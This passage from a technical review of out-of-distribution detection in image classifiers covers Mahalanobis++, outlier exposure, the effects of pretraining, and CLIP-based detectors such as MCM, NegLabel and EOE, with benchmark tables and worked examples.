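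This makes the shared covariance matrix a poor fit. Suppose class A has a variance of 1 in some direction and class B has a variance of 49, so the shared variance is 25. If an unknown image lies 5 units from the mean of class A in that direction, its squared distance is 25 using class A's own variance, but only 1 using the shared variance, which is ordinary for a known image.

Length also affects the distance directly. If a feature vector h is multiplied by a factor a, its squared distance to class k becomes

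$$a^2\,h^{T}\Sigma^{-1}h \;-\; 2a\,h^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k \;+\; \mu_k^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

For large a, the first term dominates and the image looks unfamiliar. At a = 0, only the last term remains, which is the squared distance from the class mean to the origin. If that distance is small for even one class, a feature vector of zeros looks familiar.

Müller and Hein tested this on SwinV2 by rescaling the feature vectors of the unknown images and leaving the known ones unchanged. The detector accepted none of the unknown images when they doubled the vectors' length, and all of them when they halved it or set every feature to zero.

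Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

After this change, SwinV2's features were closer to Gaussian, and its class variances were more alike. Müller and Hein's measure of how far the class variances depart from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. For the augreg ViT, it was 0.05 both before and after.

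The table gives the FPR95 for six of the 44 classifiers tested on five sets of unknown images, and the average for all 44.

| Classifier | Five sets, Mahalanobis (%) | Five sets, Mahalanobis++ (%) | NINCO, Mahalanobis (%) | NINCO, Mahalanobis++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| DeiT3-B | 39.8 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 25.0 | 21.0 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| ViT-B (augreg) | 25.7 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
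| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-50 (contrastive training) | 95.5 | 44.5 | 98.3 | 59.6 |
| Average of 44 | 42.5 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 42.9 |

The first four classifiers in the table were also trained on ImageNet-21K. Across the five sets, Mahalanobis++ improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance for 41 of the 44 classifiers and was the best score tested for 30. Its FPR95 averaged 34.9%, compared with 41.8% for the relative Mahalanobis distance, 41.9% for ViM, 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 52.7% for the MSP. Dividing the feature vectors by their length also improved the relative distance, lowering its average FPR95 to 38.9%.

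Two of the three exceptions were augreg ViTs, whose feature vectors already had similar lengths. This supports the explanation, because normalisation had little variation in length to remove. The third was the standard ResNet-50. Normalising its features helped on the two near-distribution sets, where the average FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4%, but hurt on the other three, where it rose from 32.2% to 43.0%. For that network, feature length apparently helps detect images that look very different from the training data.

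Later work suggests that discarding the lengths of feature vectors completely is not always best. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) adjusts the lengths by an amount chosen for each classifier, using only images of known classes. In most settings this did better than a fixed normalisation.

Two other methods use the distances to all classes instead of only the nearest. *MahaVar* (2026) adds the variance of the distances across classes. Suppose one image has squared distances of 4, 20 and 24 to three classes, and another has 4, 6 and 8. Mahalanobis++ gives both images the same score because their smallest distances are equal. But only the first clearly belongs to one class, and its variance is 75, compared with 2.7 for the second. Lee and Kang's VarRatio divides the smallest distance by this variance, which leaves no constant to choose. VarRatio did better than Mahalanobis++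 on 16 of 17 networks.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compared 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers, using difficult images from ImageNet-1K's validation set. A score from the Mahalanobis family was the best, or within 2.3 points of the best, for every classifier. But no combination of detector and classifier had an FPR95 below 64.4%.

### Plain black, white and grey images

Bitterwolf and colleagues published 17 sets of 400 simple synthetic images alongside the NINCO photographs. They include plain colours and several kinds of noise, which any good detector should reject. A detector fails on a set if its FPR95 is above 10%.

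Some of the best detectors for photographs failed badly. The table gives the FPR95 for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

| Score | Black (%) | White (%) | Grey (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A ConvNeXt that had also trained on ImageNet-21K gave identical results on these three tests. Across 26 classifiers, the Mahalanobis distance, the relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21, while cosine similarity did so on only seven. The MSP also made errors, accepting 60.5% of the images in one of the other sets on the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K.

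Feature length probably explains most of these failures. Müller and Hein found that images with little variation tend to activate a network weakly, which gives them short feature vectors. Short vectors often have a small Mahalanobis distance, which makes the images look familiar. Photographs of unknown classes don't reliably have short vectors. In many of the networks they examined, NINCO photographs had longer feature vectors on average than known images, although unknown images are usually expected to have shorter ones.

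ViM's formula has a similar weakness. α is chosen so that the energy score and αr are about equal for a typical known image, which makes their difference close to zero. If the shifted feature vector were all zeros, every logit and the residual would also be zero. With 1,000 labels, the energy score and the difference would then both be log 1,000, or 6.9, and the image would score as more familiar than a typical training image.

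Mahalanobis++ passed all 17 tests on each of the three classifiers for which Müller and Hein give failure counts in their main results. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed 5 of the tests on ConvNeXtV2, 10 on SwinV2 and 14 on a ViT pretrained as part of CLIP.

An average over photographs does not reveal such failures, and adding the synthetic images to it would barely help. Suppose a detector has a mean FPR95 of 30% over NINCO's 64 classes. If black images were added as a 65th class and the detector accepted all of them, the mean would rise only to 31.1%. Yet a camera with a covered lens or a broken sensor could send only black images, and the detector would accept every one. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of failed synthetic tests separately, alongside the results for each unknown class.

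Even a result for plain-coloured images in general may not hold for every colour. With the ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet-21K, ViM accepted 0.5% of the images in a set of mixed plain colours, but it accepted every black image.

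## Training with outliers and with wider data

A post-hoc score depends on the features and logits the classifier produces, but training can change them. Developers can train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on images outside its known classes, or train it on thousands of other classes before the known ones. Both approaches cause a problem for ImageNet-O, because the obvious source of extra classes is ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-O images.

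### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, first published in 2018, trains a classifier on two sets of images at once. The first set is the usual labelled images of known classes. The second consists of outliers, which are images of unknown classes, and the classifier learns to spread its probability evenly over all K labels when it receives one. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the general form of the objective. With cross-entropy for both terms, it is

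$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, x is a known image with label y, x′ is an outlier, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when every label has a probability of 1/K.

For an outlier with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the second term is 2.14, and its minimum is log 3, or 1.10. Its gradient with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/K, so training pushes the first logit down and the other two up until all three are equal. Logits of (3, 3, 3) and (9, 9, 9) both reach this minimum. Outlier exposure therefore directly lowers the MSP of outliers but doesn't force their logits to be small, and MaxLogit and energy rely on outliers having small logits. A variant called EnergyOE trains the energy score directly.

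The two terms can conflict. Suppose there are as many photographs of T. rex among the outliers as of triceratops among the known images, and the network can't yet distinguish the two animals. With 1,000 labels and λ = 0.5, the loss on these images is lowest when the network gives both animals a triceratops probability of (1 + 0.5/1000)/1.5, or 67%. To reduce the loss further, it has to learn features that separate them, which ordinary training does little to encourage. If it can't, it also becomes less confident on images of triceratops.

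Outliers close to the known classes should therefore be more useful for training than distant ones. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested this with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, three sets of outliers, and Tiny ImageNet as the unknown images. Images generated to resemble CIFAR-100 helped most, CIFAR-10 came second, and images of house numbers helped least.

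The outliers also need to resemble the images the detector will receive. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues found that outlier exposure raised AUROC on near-distribution images from 80.3% to 88.3%, but the outliers were similar to one of the two test sets. On far-distribution images, outlier exposure reached 81.4%, while rotation prediction, which uses no outliers, reached 88.4%. Li and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs as outliers did not improve its detection of handwritten digits. The classifier also lost more than 10% of its accuracy on known classes under covariate shift, a serious drawback if users' photographs differ in style from the training images.

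### An extra class, logit normalisation and synthetic outliers

Developers can instead add a "none of these" label and train the classifier to assign it to outliers. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this was fairly common before neural networks, which need outliers to learn such a label. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests both this method and outlier exposure on photographs of plant diseases. It treats the extra class as a rough upper bound on what is possible when developers already have labelled examples of the unknown images, which it calls a demanding assumption. Adding a class also disrupts a trained classifier's features, so the extra-class version had to be retrained from general ImageNet weights. With outlier exposure, the existing classifier could be fine-tuned without changing its labels.

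A method called MOS does not need outside images. It divides the known classes into groups and gives each group an "others" label, using images from the other groups as examples. The network learns that a violin is not one of the animals, but its training includes no animals from outside the known classes.

Logit normalisation, or LogitNorm, uses only known images and changes the loss. Once a classifier labels a training image correctly, it can still reduce the ordinary loss by making all its logits larger. Doubling logits of (5, 3, 1) to (10, 6, 2) raises the top probability from 87% to 98%, although the evidence for the label relative to the others is the same. LogitNorm removes this incentive by dividing the list of logits z by its length before softmax:

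$$-\log\frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

where τ is a fixed temperature. Both sets of logits now have the same loss, and the network can only improve by changing their proportions.

Other methods make artificial outliers. VOS fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each known class and samples from its low-density edges. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) compares it with outlier exposure in an object detector trained on PASCAL. Without any outside data, VOS had an AUROC of 88.7% on unknown objects from COCO, close to the 90.2% of outlier exposure with real photographs. PASCAL has only 20 classes, though, and *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* still describes it as a key challenge to produce outliers that are varied, representative and distinct from the known classes.

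Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on larger sets of known classes. The table gives AUROC for near and far out-of-distribution images. Ordinary training is paired with the MSP. NPOS is similar to VOS but doesn't assume Gaussian features.

| Training method | 200 classes, near (%) | 200 classes, far (%) | 1,000 classes, near (%) | 1,000 classes, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
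| Outlier exposure | 84.8 | 89.0 | – | – |
| MOS | 69.8 | 80.5 | 72.9 | 82.8 |
| LogitNorm | 82.7 | 93.0 | 74.6 | 91.5 |
| VOS | 82.5 | 91.0 | – | – |
| NPOS | 79.4 | 94.5 | – | – |

Only outlier exposure improved near-distribution detection over ordinary training, and only by 1.5 points. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) lists its outliers as the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. LogitNorm improved far-distribution detection considerably but made near-distribution detection slightly worse. MOS did badly here, but when the known images also changed in style, its AUROC fell the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%, while most detectors lost more than ten points.

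The table has gaps for VOS and NPOS because, with 1,000 classes, these methods needed more computing power than Zhang and colleagues had. Zhang and colleagues also left out outlier exposure because they could not easily find outliers whose classes did not overlap with those of the test images, and because no relevant method had yet covered ImageNet-1K.

### Outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K

Outlier exposure at first worked only on smaller images, such as the 64-by-64-pixel photographs of Tiny ImageNet. Researchers have since extended it to full-size ImageNet-1K images by fine-tuning an already trained classifier. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of the method on a ResNet-50, most of them fine-tuned for four epochs (passes through the training data). The outliers came from ImageNet-21K-P,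 a version of ImageNet-21K without its rarest classes. The table gives averages over four test sets of species, scenes and textures.

| Method | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Accuracy on known classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 75.2 | 76.7 | 68.7 |
| Mahalanobis++, no outliers | 49.5 | 88.1 | 68.7 |
| MixOE | 70.1 | 78.9 | 76.2 |
| EnergyOE | 66.9 | 79.9 | 74.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 61.9 | 81.6 | 75.9 |
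| DivOE | 60.1 | 82.0 | 75.7 |
| VPC | 56.5 | 84.7 | 76.1 |
| RecOE | 36.3 | 91.1 | 75.7 |

MixOE blends known images with outliers, DivOE alters the outliers to make them more varied, and VPC arranges feature vectors around fixed reference points. Shen and colleagues' own method, RecOE, learns two sets of 512 directions in the feature space, one for known images and one for outliers. It then measures how much of a new image's feature vector each set fails to reconstruct:

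$$S_{\text{RecOE}} = E_{\text{outlier}} - E_{\text{known}}$$

The score is high when the known-class directions reconstruct the image better. This resembles the Residual score, except that RecOE learns the directions from both outliers and known images and adjusts the network at the same time. The second set of directions adds little, as a version with only the known-class directions had an FPR95 of 38.2%.

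The comparison with post-hoc scores is less reliable than the comparison among the outlier methods. The MSP and Mahalanobis++ results come from a network with 68.7% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the original ResNet-50. Shen and colleagues also trained a version of RecOE that left this network unchanged and learned only the two sets of directions. Its FPR95 was 46.8%, 2.7 points lower than that of Mahalanobis++ on the same network. Most of RecOE's advantage therefore comes from fine-tuning, which both exposed the network to outliers and made it more accurate.

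RecOE's results also varied widely between test sets. It accepted 7.9% of the species photographs from iNaturalist but 55.1% of the texture close-ups. Mahalanobis++ accepted only 5.7% of those close-ups. ImageNet-21K has many classes of plants and animals, so its outliers probably resemble the species photographs much more than the textures. With 800 classes of ImageNet-1K as outliers for 100 known classes, RecOE had a better FPR95 than ordinary outlier exposure (63.6% against 69.2%) but a worse AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%).

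On near-distribution images, RecOE had an FPR95 of 41.2%, compared with 63.3% for VPC and 71.2% for Mahalanobis++. This would be a large advance, but Shen and colleagues don't name the test sets. A common choice is SSB-hard, which *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) describes as 49,000 images of 980 classes from ImageNet-21K. If they used it without removing those classes from the outliers, the network had already been trained to give low-confidence predictions on many of the test classes.

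Training a classifier on unfiltered ImageNet-21K outliers would teach it to give low confidence to the photographs in ImageNet-O, which are the ones used to test it. A fair result would require first removing those photographs and their classes from the training data.

### Pretraining on more classes

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K may help a network detect unknown classes, even though it does not teach the network to reject anything. The network first learns to label thousands of classes. Developers then replace its last layer with one for the 1,000 known classes and fine-tune it on ImageNet-1K. Distinguishing a T. rex from a triceratops in the first stage requires more specific features than ImageNet-1K alone does, and fine-tuning may preserve some of them. Dietterich and Guyer found a similar benefit on CIFAR-100, where training on 80 extra classes improved detection.

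Bitterwolf and colleagues used NINCO, their hand-checked set of 64 unknown classes, to test several networks with and without this pretraining. The table gives the mean FPR95 over the 64 classes for the MSP and for whichever score did best on each network.

| Network | Accuracy, without → with (%) | MSP, FPR95 without → with (%) | Best score, FPR95 without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 81.1 → 86.0 | 69.5 → 51.9 | 57.1 → 27.5 |
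| BiT | 78.0 → 82.3 | 78.8 → 67.8 | 64.1 → 40.7 |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6 → 86.3 | 69.9 → 51.1 | 60.0 → 37.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4 → 86.3 | 64.7 → 47.2 | 58.6 → 40.5 |
| DeiT3-B | 85.1 → 86.7 | 67.3 → 61.8 | 56.9 → 47.7 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.1 → 85.6 | 65.3 → 50.7 | 54.4 → 45.4 |

The best score always used the feature vector, and on most networks it gained more from pretraining than the MSP did. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes the classifier more accurate, which improves the MSP, and also produces better features, which the MSP only partly uses. The second effect is clearest in BiT. With pretraining, its accuracy was 82.3%, below that of several networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone, but its best score beat all of theirs by a wide margin.

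Other kinds of pretraining gave higher accuracy without the same improvement in detection. Adding 300 million images from a collection called JFT to an EfficientNet's training raised its accuracy from 84.9% to 86.8%, but its best FPR95 got slightly worse, rising from 53.7% to 55.7%. The training method, noisy student, uses an earlier classifier to label the extra images with the known classes. The network therefore saw many more images but learned no new classes, which may be why detection did not improve. Pretraining on images with captions, as in CLIP, also helped detection less than ImageNet-21K did, despite high accuracy.

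The details of training also affect detection. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, compared 296 vision transformers. The best had an FPR95 below 30% on NINCO, with ImageNet-21K pretraining and the Mahalanobis distance. For most of the pretrained networks, fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.01 gave an FPR95 near 0% on plain colours and noise. With a rate of 0.03, the FPR95 was never below 30%, though accuracy hardly changed. A developer who chose the learning rate by accuracy could therefore easily end up with a detector that accepts blank images.

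Müller and Hein also tested the networks after pretraining on ImageNet-21K but before fine-tuning on the known classes. Some had an FPR95 of about 40% on NINCO, better than any network trained only on ImageNet-1K. Fine-tuning always improved the FPR95 further. So although fine-tuning may discard some distinctions between unknown classes, it must also make the known classes easier to recognise as a group.

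### Pretraining with and without labels

Self-supervised pretraining learns from images without class labels, for instance by training a network to produce similar features for two crops of the same photograph. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, compared it with supervised pretraining when the unknown classes had already appeared in the pretraining data. They took publicly available networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained only a new last layer on a different set of known classes. The table gives their results for a small vision transformer, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and the MSP as the score. iBOT and DINO are self-supervised methods.

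| Pretraining | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, unfamiliar scenes (%) | AUROC, ImageNet classes seen in pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75.7 | 73.9 | 89.5 |
| iBOT | 78.5 | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| DINO | 76.5 | 78.2 | 56.6 |

The self-supervised networks were more accurate and did better on the unfamiliar scenes, but were close to chance on the classes they had seen in pretraining. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the images are arranged in the feature space. Supervised pretraining pulls images of a class together, so an unknown class forms a compact cluster that tends to stay outside the regions the last layer assigns to known classes. Self-supervised pretraining leaves those images more scattered, and some fall inside these regions. Miyai and colleagues recommend a nearest-neighbour score on the pretrained features, which ignores the boundaries between known labels.

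CIFAR-100 images are tiny and blurred when enlarged, so the supervised network might partly have been responding to the sharpness of the ImageNet photographs. But the same pattern appeared with Food-101, a collection of ordinary food photographs. A supervised ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 93.6% on this comparison, and one pretrained with MoCo v2, a self-supervised method, had 68.7%.

### The overlap with ImageNet-O

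Hendrycks and colleagues warn that training on ImageNet-21K makes ImageNet-O trivial. This applies most clearly to a classifier that keeps all of its ImageNet-21K labels, because it could reject any image whose top label is outside the 1,000 known classes. Most pretrained classifiers in this literature lose those labels in fine-tuning, and ImageNet-O is far from trivial for them. Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50 was only about five points above chance after such pretraining, and the pretrained ViT tested by Wang and colleagues still accepted more than a third of the ImageNet-O images.

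Researchers had already raised a similar concern about smaller tests. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports an AUROC of 95.5% for a pretrained vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones. Many CIFAR classes also appear in ImageNet-21K, so the model may have scored well partly because it had already learned the unknown classes.

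Bitterwolf and colleagues checked for this effect on NINCO. They found that 55 of its 64 classes overlap with ImageNet-21K and nine do not, and compared the benefit of pretraining for the two groups. They saw no substantial difference overall. Their results cover seven pairs of networks with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, and the average reduction in FPR95 depends on the score:

| Score | Reduction on 55 overlapping classes (points) | Reduction on 9 other classes (points) |
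|---|---|---|
| MSP | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.5 | 21.2 |

With the MSP, all seven pairs gained more on the overlapping classes, as expected if prior exposure helped, but six of the seven gained more on the other classes with the Mahalanobis distance. Nine classes are too few for a firm conclusion, and Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that the two groups also differ in difficulty. Still, the results make it unlikely that prior exposure explains most of the benefit for the Mahalanobis distance.

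However, this check can't rule out that overlap with ImageNet-21K affects results on ImageNet-O. NINCO overlaps with ImageNet-21K mainly in its classes, since nearly all its photographs come from other sources. ImageNet-O's photographs are in ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on that dataset may have seen each test image many times, with its correct label.

A more direct test is to remove the unknown classes from pretraining. *OpenPatch* (2023) did this for three-dimensional shapes, removing every class identical or related to those in the test. Detection became slightly worse, which the paper attributes mostly to the smaller amount of training data. An equivalent test for ImageNet-O would pretrain one model on ImageNet-21K without the ImageNet-O classes and, as a control, another without an equal number of random classes.

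### What counts as unknown after pretraining

If a classifier learned the label "T. rex" in pretraining and lost it in fine-tuning, T. rex is still an unknown class because the classifier can no longer output that label, even though the network has already trained on images of it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raises the same problem for distribution shift in general, and suggests that test performance may reflect how far the test data are from the training and pretraining data combined.

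The kind of unknown class that matters depends on how the classifier is used. If people upload photographs of everyday objects to a classifier of dog breeds, most of those objects will have appeared in a large pretraining collection, so a test with classes seen in pretraining is realistic. Miyai and colleagues expect this overlap to become more common as pretraining collections grow. But such a test may overestimate how well a model detects a newly invented product or a species that no collection includes. ImageNet-O can measure detection of classes like these only if its own classes are absent from pretraining.

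Even a class that appeared in pretraining can be hard to detect as unknown. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a ViT trained to label ImageNet-21K identified 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals and mistook only 6% for sea lions. ImageNet-1K includes sea lions but not fur seals. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the ViT with the Mahalanobis distance was the best detector in their comparison, but it accepted 98% of the fur seals as known.

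## Detecting unknown classes by comparing images with text labels

After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the ViT no longer had a label for the fur seals it once recognised. Models that compare images with text don't have this problem, because anyone can add a label by typing its name. A different kind of detector can therefore check whether some other name fits the image better than the names of the known classes.

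### How CLIP labels an image

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. They trained together on 400 million images with text from the internet, learning to give an image and its own description similar vectors. To classify a photograph, CLIP goes through these steps:

1. Insert each known class name into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a triceratops", and compute the phrase's vector t_k.
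2. Compute the photograph's vector h.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between h and each t_k.
4. Output the name with the highest similarity.

This is zero-shot classification, meaning the model needs no training images of the known classes. A new task only requires a new list of names, but CLIP still has to pick a name from that list.

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this classifier into a detector called maximum concept matching (MCM). It applies softmax to the similarities and keeps the largest probability:

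$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_k \frac{e^{\cos(h,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,t_j)/\tau}}$$

where τ is the temperature. As Liang and colleagues point out, this is the same calculation as the maximum softmax probability (MSP), with similarities in place of logits. Ming and colleagues normally set τ to 1. With 1,000 names, every probability is then close to 0.1%, because CLIP's similarities differ so little, but a detector only needs the ranking. At this temperature, MCM ranks images much as LogitGap does.

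Ming and colleagues also explain why softmax helps CLIP when it often hurts ordinary classifiers. An unknown image tends to be about equally similar to all the known names, while a known image is clearly more similar to one of them than to the rest. The largest similarity alone does not reflect this difference. They prove that if an unknown image's similarities to the known names are close enough to equal, softmax with a sufficiently high temperature never gives a higher false positive rate than the largest similarity alone.

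MCM works very well with short lists of classes, which offer fewer names for an unknown image to resemble. On four sets of images of species, scenes and textures, its average FPR95 was 0.3% with ten known ImageNet classes and 32.6% with 100. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 43.9% with all 1,000.

### NegLabel

Jiang and colleagues' own method, NegLabel, adds thousands of words that don't describe any known class, which they call negative labels. The score is the share of an image's total similarity that falls on the known names:

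$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,t_k)/\tau}+\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h,n_m)/\tau}}$$

where n_1 to n_M are the vectors of the negative labels and τ is 0.01.

Suppose triceratops, Komodo dragon and violin are the only known classes. The similarities below are invented, but CLIP's similarities are typically around 0.3 for a matching text and 0.1 for an unrelated one.

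| Text | Photograph of a T. rex | Photograph of a triceratops |
|---|---|---|
| triceratops (known) | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Komodo dragon (known) | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| violin (known) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| glacier (negative) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Tyrannosaurus rex (negative) | 0.31 | 0.28 |

At a temperature of 0.01, these similarities give the following scores.

| Score | Photograph of a T. rex | Photograph of a triceratops |
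|---|---|---|
| MCM | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| NegLabel with "glacier" only | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| NegLabel with both negative labels | 4.8% | 95.3% |

MCM is very confident about both photographs. Adding the label "glacier" doesn't change that, because neither looks like a glacier. But the label "Tyrannosaurus rex" easily separates them, even though the image vectors haven't changed.

NegLabel adds up an image's similarities to all the known class names, so unlike MCM it doesn't give a photograph of a husky a lower score for also resembling a malamute.

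The negative labels are nouns and adjectives from WordNet. For each word, the method measures how similar its vector is to that of every known class name. It ignores the 5% of names closest to the word, so that a few outliers don't determine the result, and keeps the 10,000 words furthest from the remaining names, because words close to known names would match images of known classes and cause false alarms. To reduce the effect of accidental matches, the method also splits the chosen words into 100 groups, computes a score with each group, and averages the scores.

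With CLIP and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, NegLabel reduced the average FPR95 on the four test sets from MCM's 43.9% to 25.4%. It did best on the species photographs, where the FPR95 fell from 32.2% to 1.9%, and less well on textures, where it fell from 58.5% to 43.6%. With 10,000 randomly chosen words, the average was 34.7%, still lower than MCM's.

Using so many words helps because it makes chance variation smaller relative to the difference between known and unknown images. Suppose each negative label has a 1% chance of matching a known image and a 2% chance of matching an unknown one. With 100 labels, the average number of matches is 1 for known images and 2 for unknown ones, and chance variation is about as large as the difference. With 10,000 independent labels, the averages are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of only 10 and 14, so the two groups hardly overlap. But real words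 aren't independent, and a longer list eventually includes words that fit known images too. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the FPR95 was 36.1% with 1,000 words, 25.4% with 10,000 and 31.7% with 50,000.

The selection rule also discards many of the most useful words for near-distribution images. For instance, more than 5% of ImageNet-1K's classes are dog breeds, so the rule discards the name of an unlisted breed for being close to too many known names. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly that such rules of thumb fail to capture how words are related in meaning, and proposes a correction for the resulting bias.

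### Asking a language model for likely names

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the dictionary with a language model. Their method, EOE, gives the model the names of the known classes and asks for names of other things that might be mistaken for them. It has three prompts:

- The far prompt asks the model to sort the known classes into broad categories and then list things that look like those categories but are unrelated to them.
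- The near prompt asks for things that look like a given known class but belong to a different domain.
- The fine-grained prompt asks for members of the same broad category that are missing from the list, such as other species of bird.

EOE then applies softmax to the known and suggested names together. Its score is the largest probability of a known name, minus a fraction β of the largest probability of a suggested one:

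$$S_{\text{EOE}} = \max_{k\,\in\,\text{known}} p_k - \beta \max_{m\,\in\,\text{suggested}} p_m$$

Cao and colleagues set β to 0.25. If the language model generates the labels "Tyrannosaurus rex" and "glacier" in the example above, and the temperature is still 0.01, the T. rex photograph scores −0.19 and the triceratops photograph scores 0.94.

They also tested giving the detector the true names of the unknown classes. With 200 bird species as the known classes and photographs of places as the unknown ones, the FPR95 was 6.7% for MCM, 0.4% for EOE and 0.3% with the true names. The language model's guesses worked nearly as well as the true names, but birds are easy to tell from places.

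*Vision Also You Need* (2026) gives a multimodal language model a photograph and the name of the known class. The worked example in its near prompt lists a grey wolf, a black stone and a red panda as lookalikes for a husky. Such a list could help reject a photograph of a stone, but wouldn't help much with an unlisted breed of dog.

### What happens when only the names change

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues tested how much the choice of names matters. Their benchmark consists of 655 photographs from ImageNet-1K's own validation set that turned out to show no known class. They used eight models of the CLIP type and kept the images, the known names and the NegLabel score the same throughout. Only the list of negative labels changed:

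- The WordNet list had 5,000 words, selected by NegLabel's rule.
- For the list of near siblings, GPT-5.4 wrote 20 names for each known class that someone could easily confuse with it in a photograph. For "German shepherd", the prompt gives "Dutch shepherd" and "Bohemian shepherd" as examples. After the removal of known names and their synonyms, about 19,600 names remained.
- The list of true names contained the correct labels of the unknown images, 522 in all for Fi-ImageNet-1K.

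The table gives the FPR95 averaged over the eight models, with MCM and EOE for comparison. EOE used 500 names from its fine-grained prompt.

| Names added | Fi-ImageNet-1K (%) | ImageNet-O (%) | NINCO (%) | iNaturalist plants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 79.7 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 41.8 |
| EOE | 70.2 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 29.8 |
| WordNet | 74.6 | 57.6 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| Near siblings | 58.6 | 53.4 | 50.4 | 40.4 |
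| WordNet and near siblings | 58.8 | 47.6 | 40.7 | 5.2 |
| True names | 13.8 | 19.0 | 5.3 | – |

The best list depends on the unknown classes. WordNet detects the plant photographs almost perfectly, probably because ImageNet-1K has few plants, so many other plant names are far enough from the known names for the rule to keep them. Near siblings barely help there, but they do much better than WordNet on Fi-ImageNet-1K, where many images show close relatives of known classes. The combined list is best on ImageNet-O, which contains both close relatives and more distant classes. A language model asked for lookalikes of 1,000 mostly everyday things and animals could plausibly suggest "Tyrannosaurus rex" as a sibling of "triceratops", but it might not suggest "photosphere".

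EOE's results varied much more with the wording of the prompt. On Fi-ImageNet-1K, EOE had an FPR95 of 83.4% with its near prompt, which was worse than adding no names, and 70.2% with its fine-grained prompt. Even with the same prompt, results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

Asking for more siblings does not give results as good as using the true names. Rozumnyi and colleagues merged the lists from ten runs and varied the number of names per known class. On NINCO, going from 5 to 60 names lowered the FPR95 from 49.9% to 40.6%. On Fi-ImageNet-1K, the FPR95 levelled off at about 59% with 20 to 40 names and rose to 60.9% with all of them. They chose 20 siblings and 5,000 WordNet words partly because of results on this benchmark, so someone without test images might choose worse values.

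### Missing names or missing visual information

Supplying the true names reduced the average FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1K from 58.6% to 13.8% without changing the image vectors. For most of these photographs, the vectors must therefore already contain enough information to distinguish the unknown class from the known ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from this that the main limit is the list of names.

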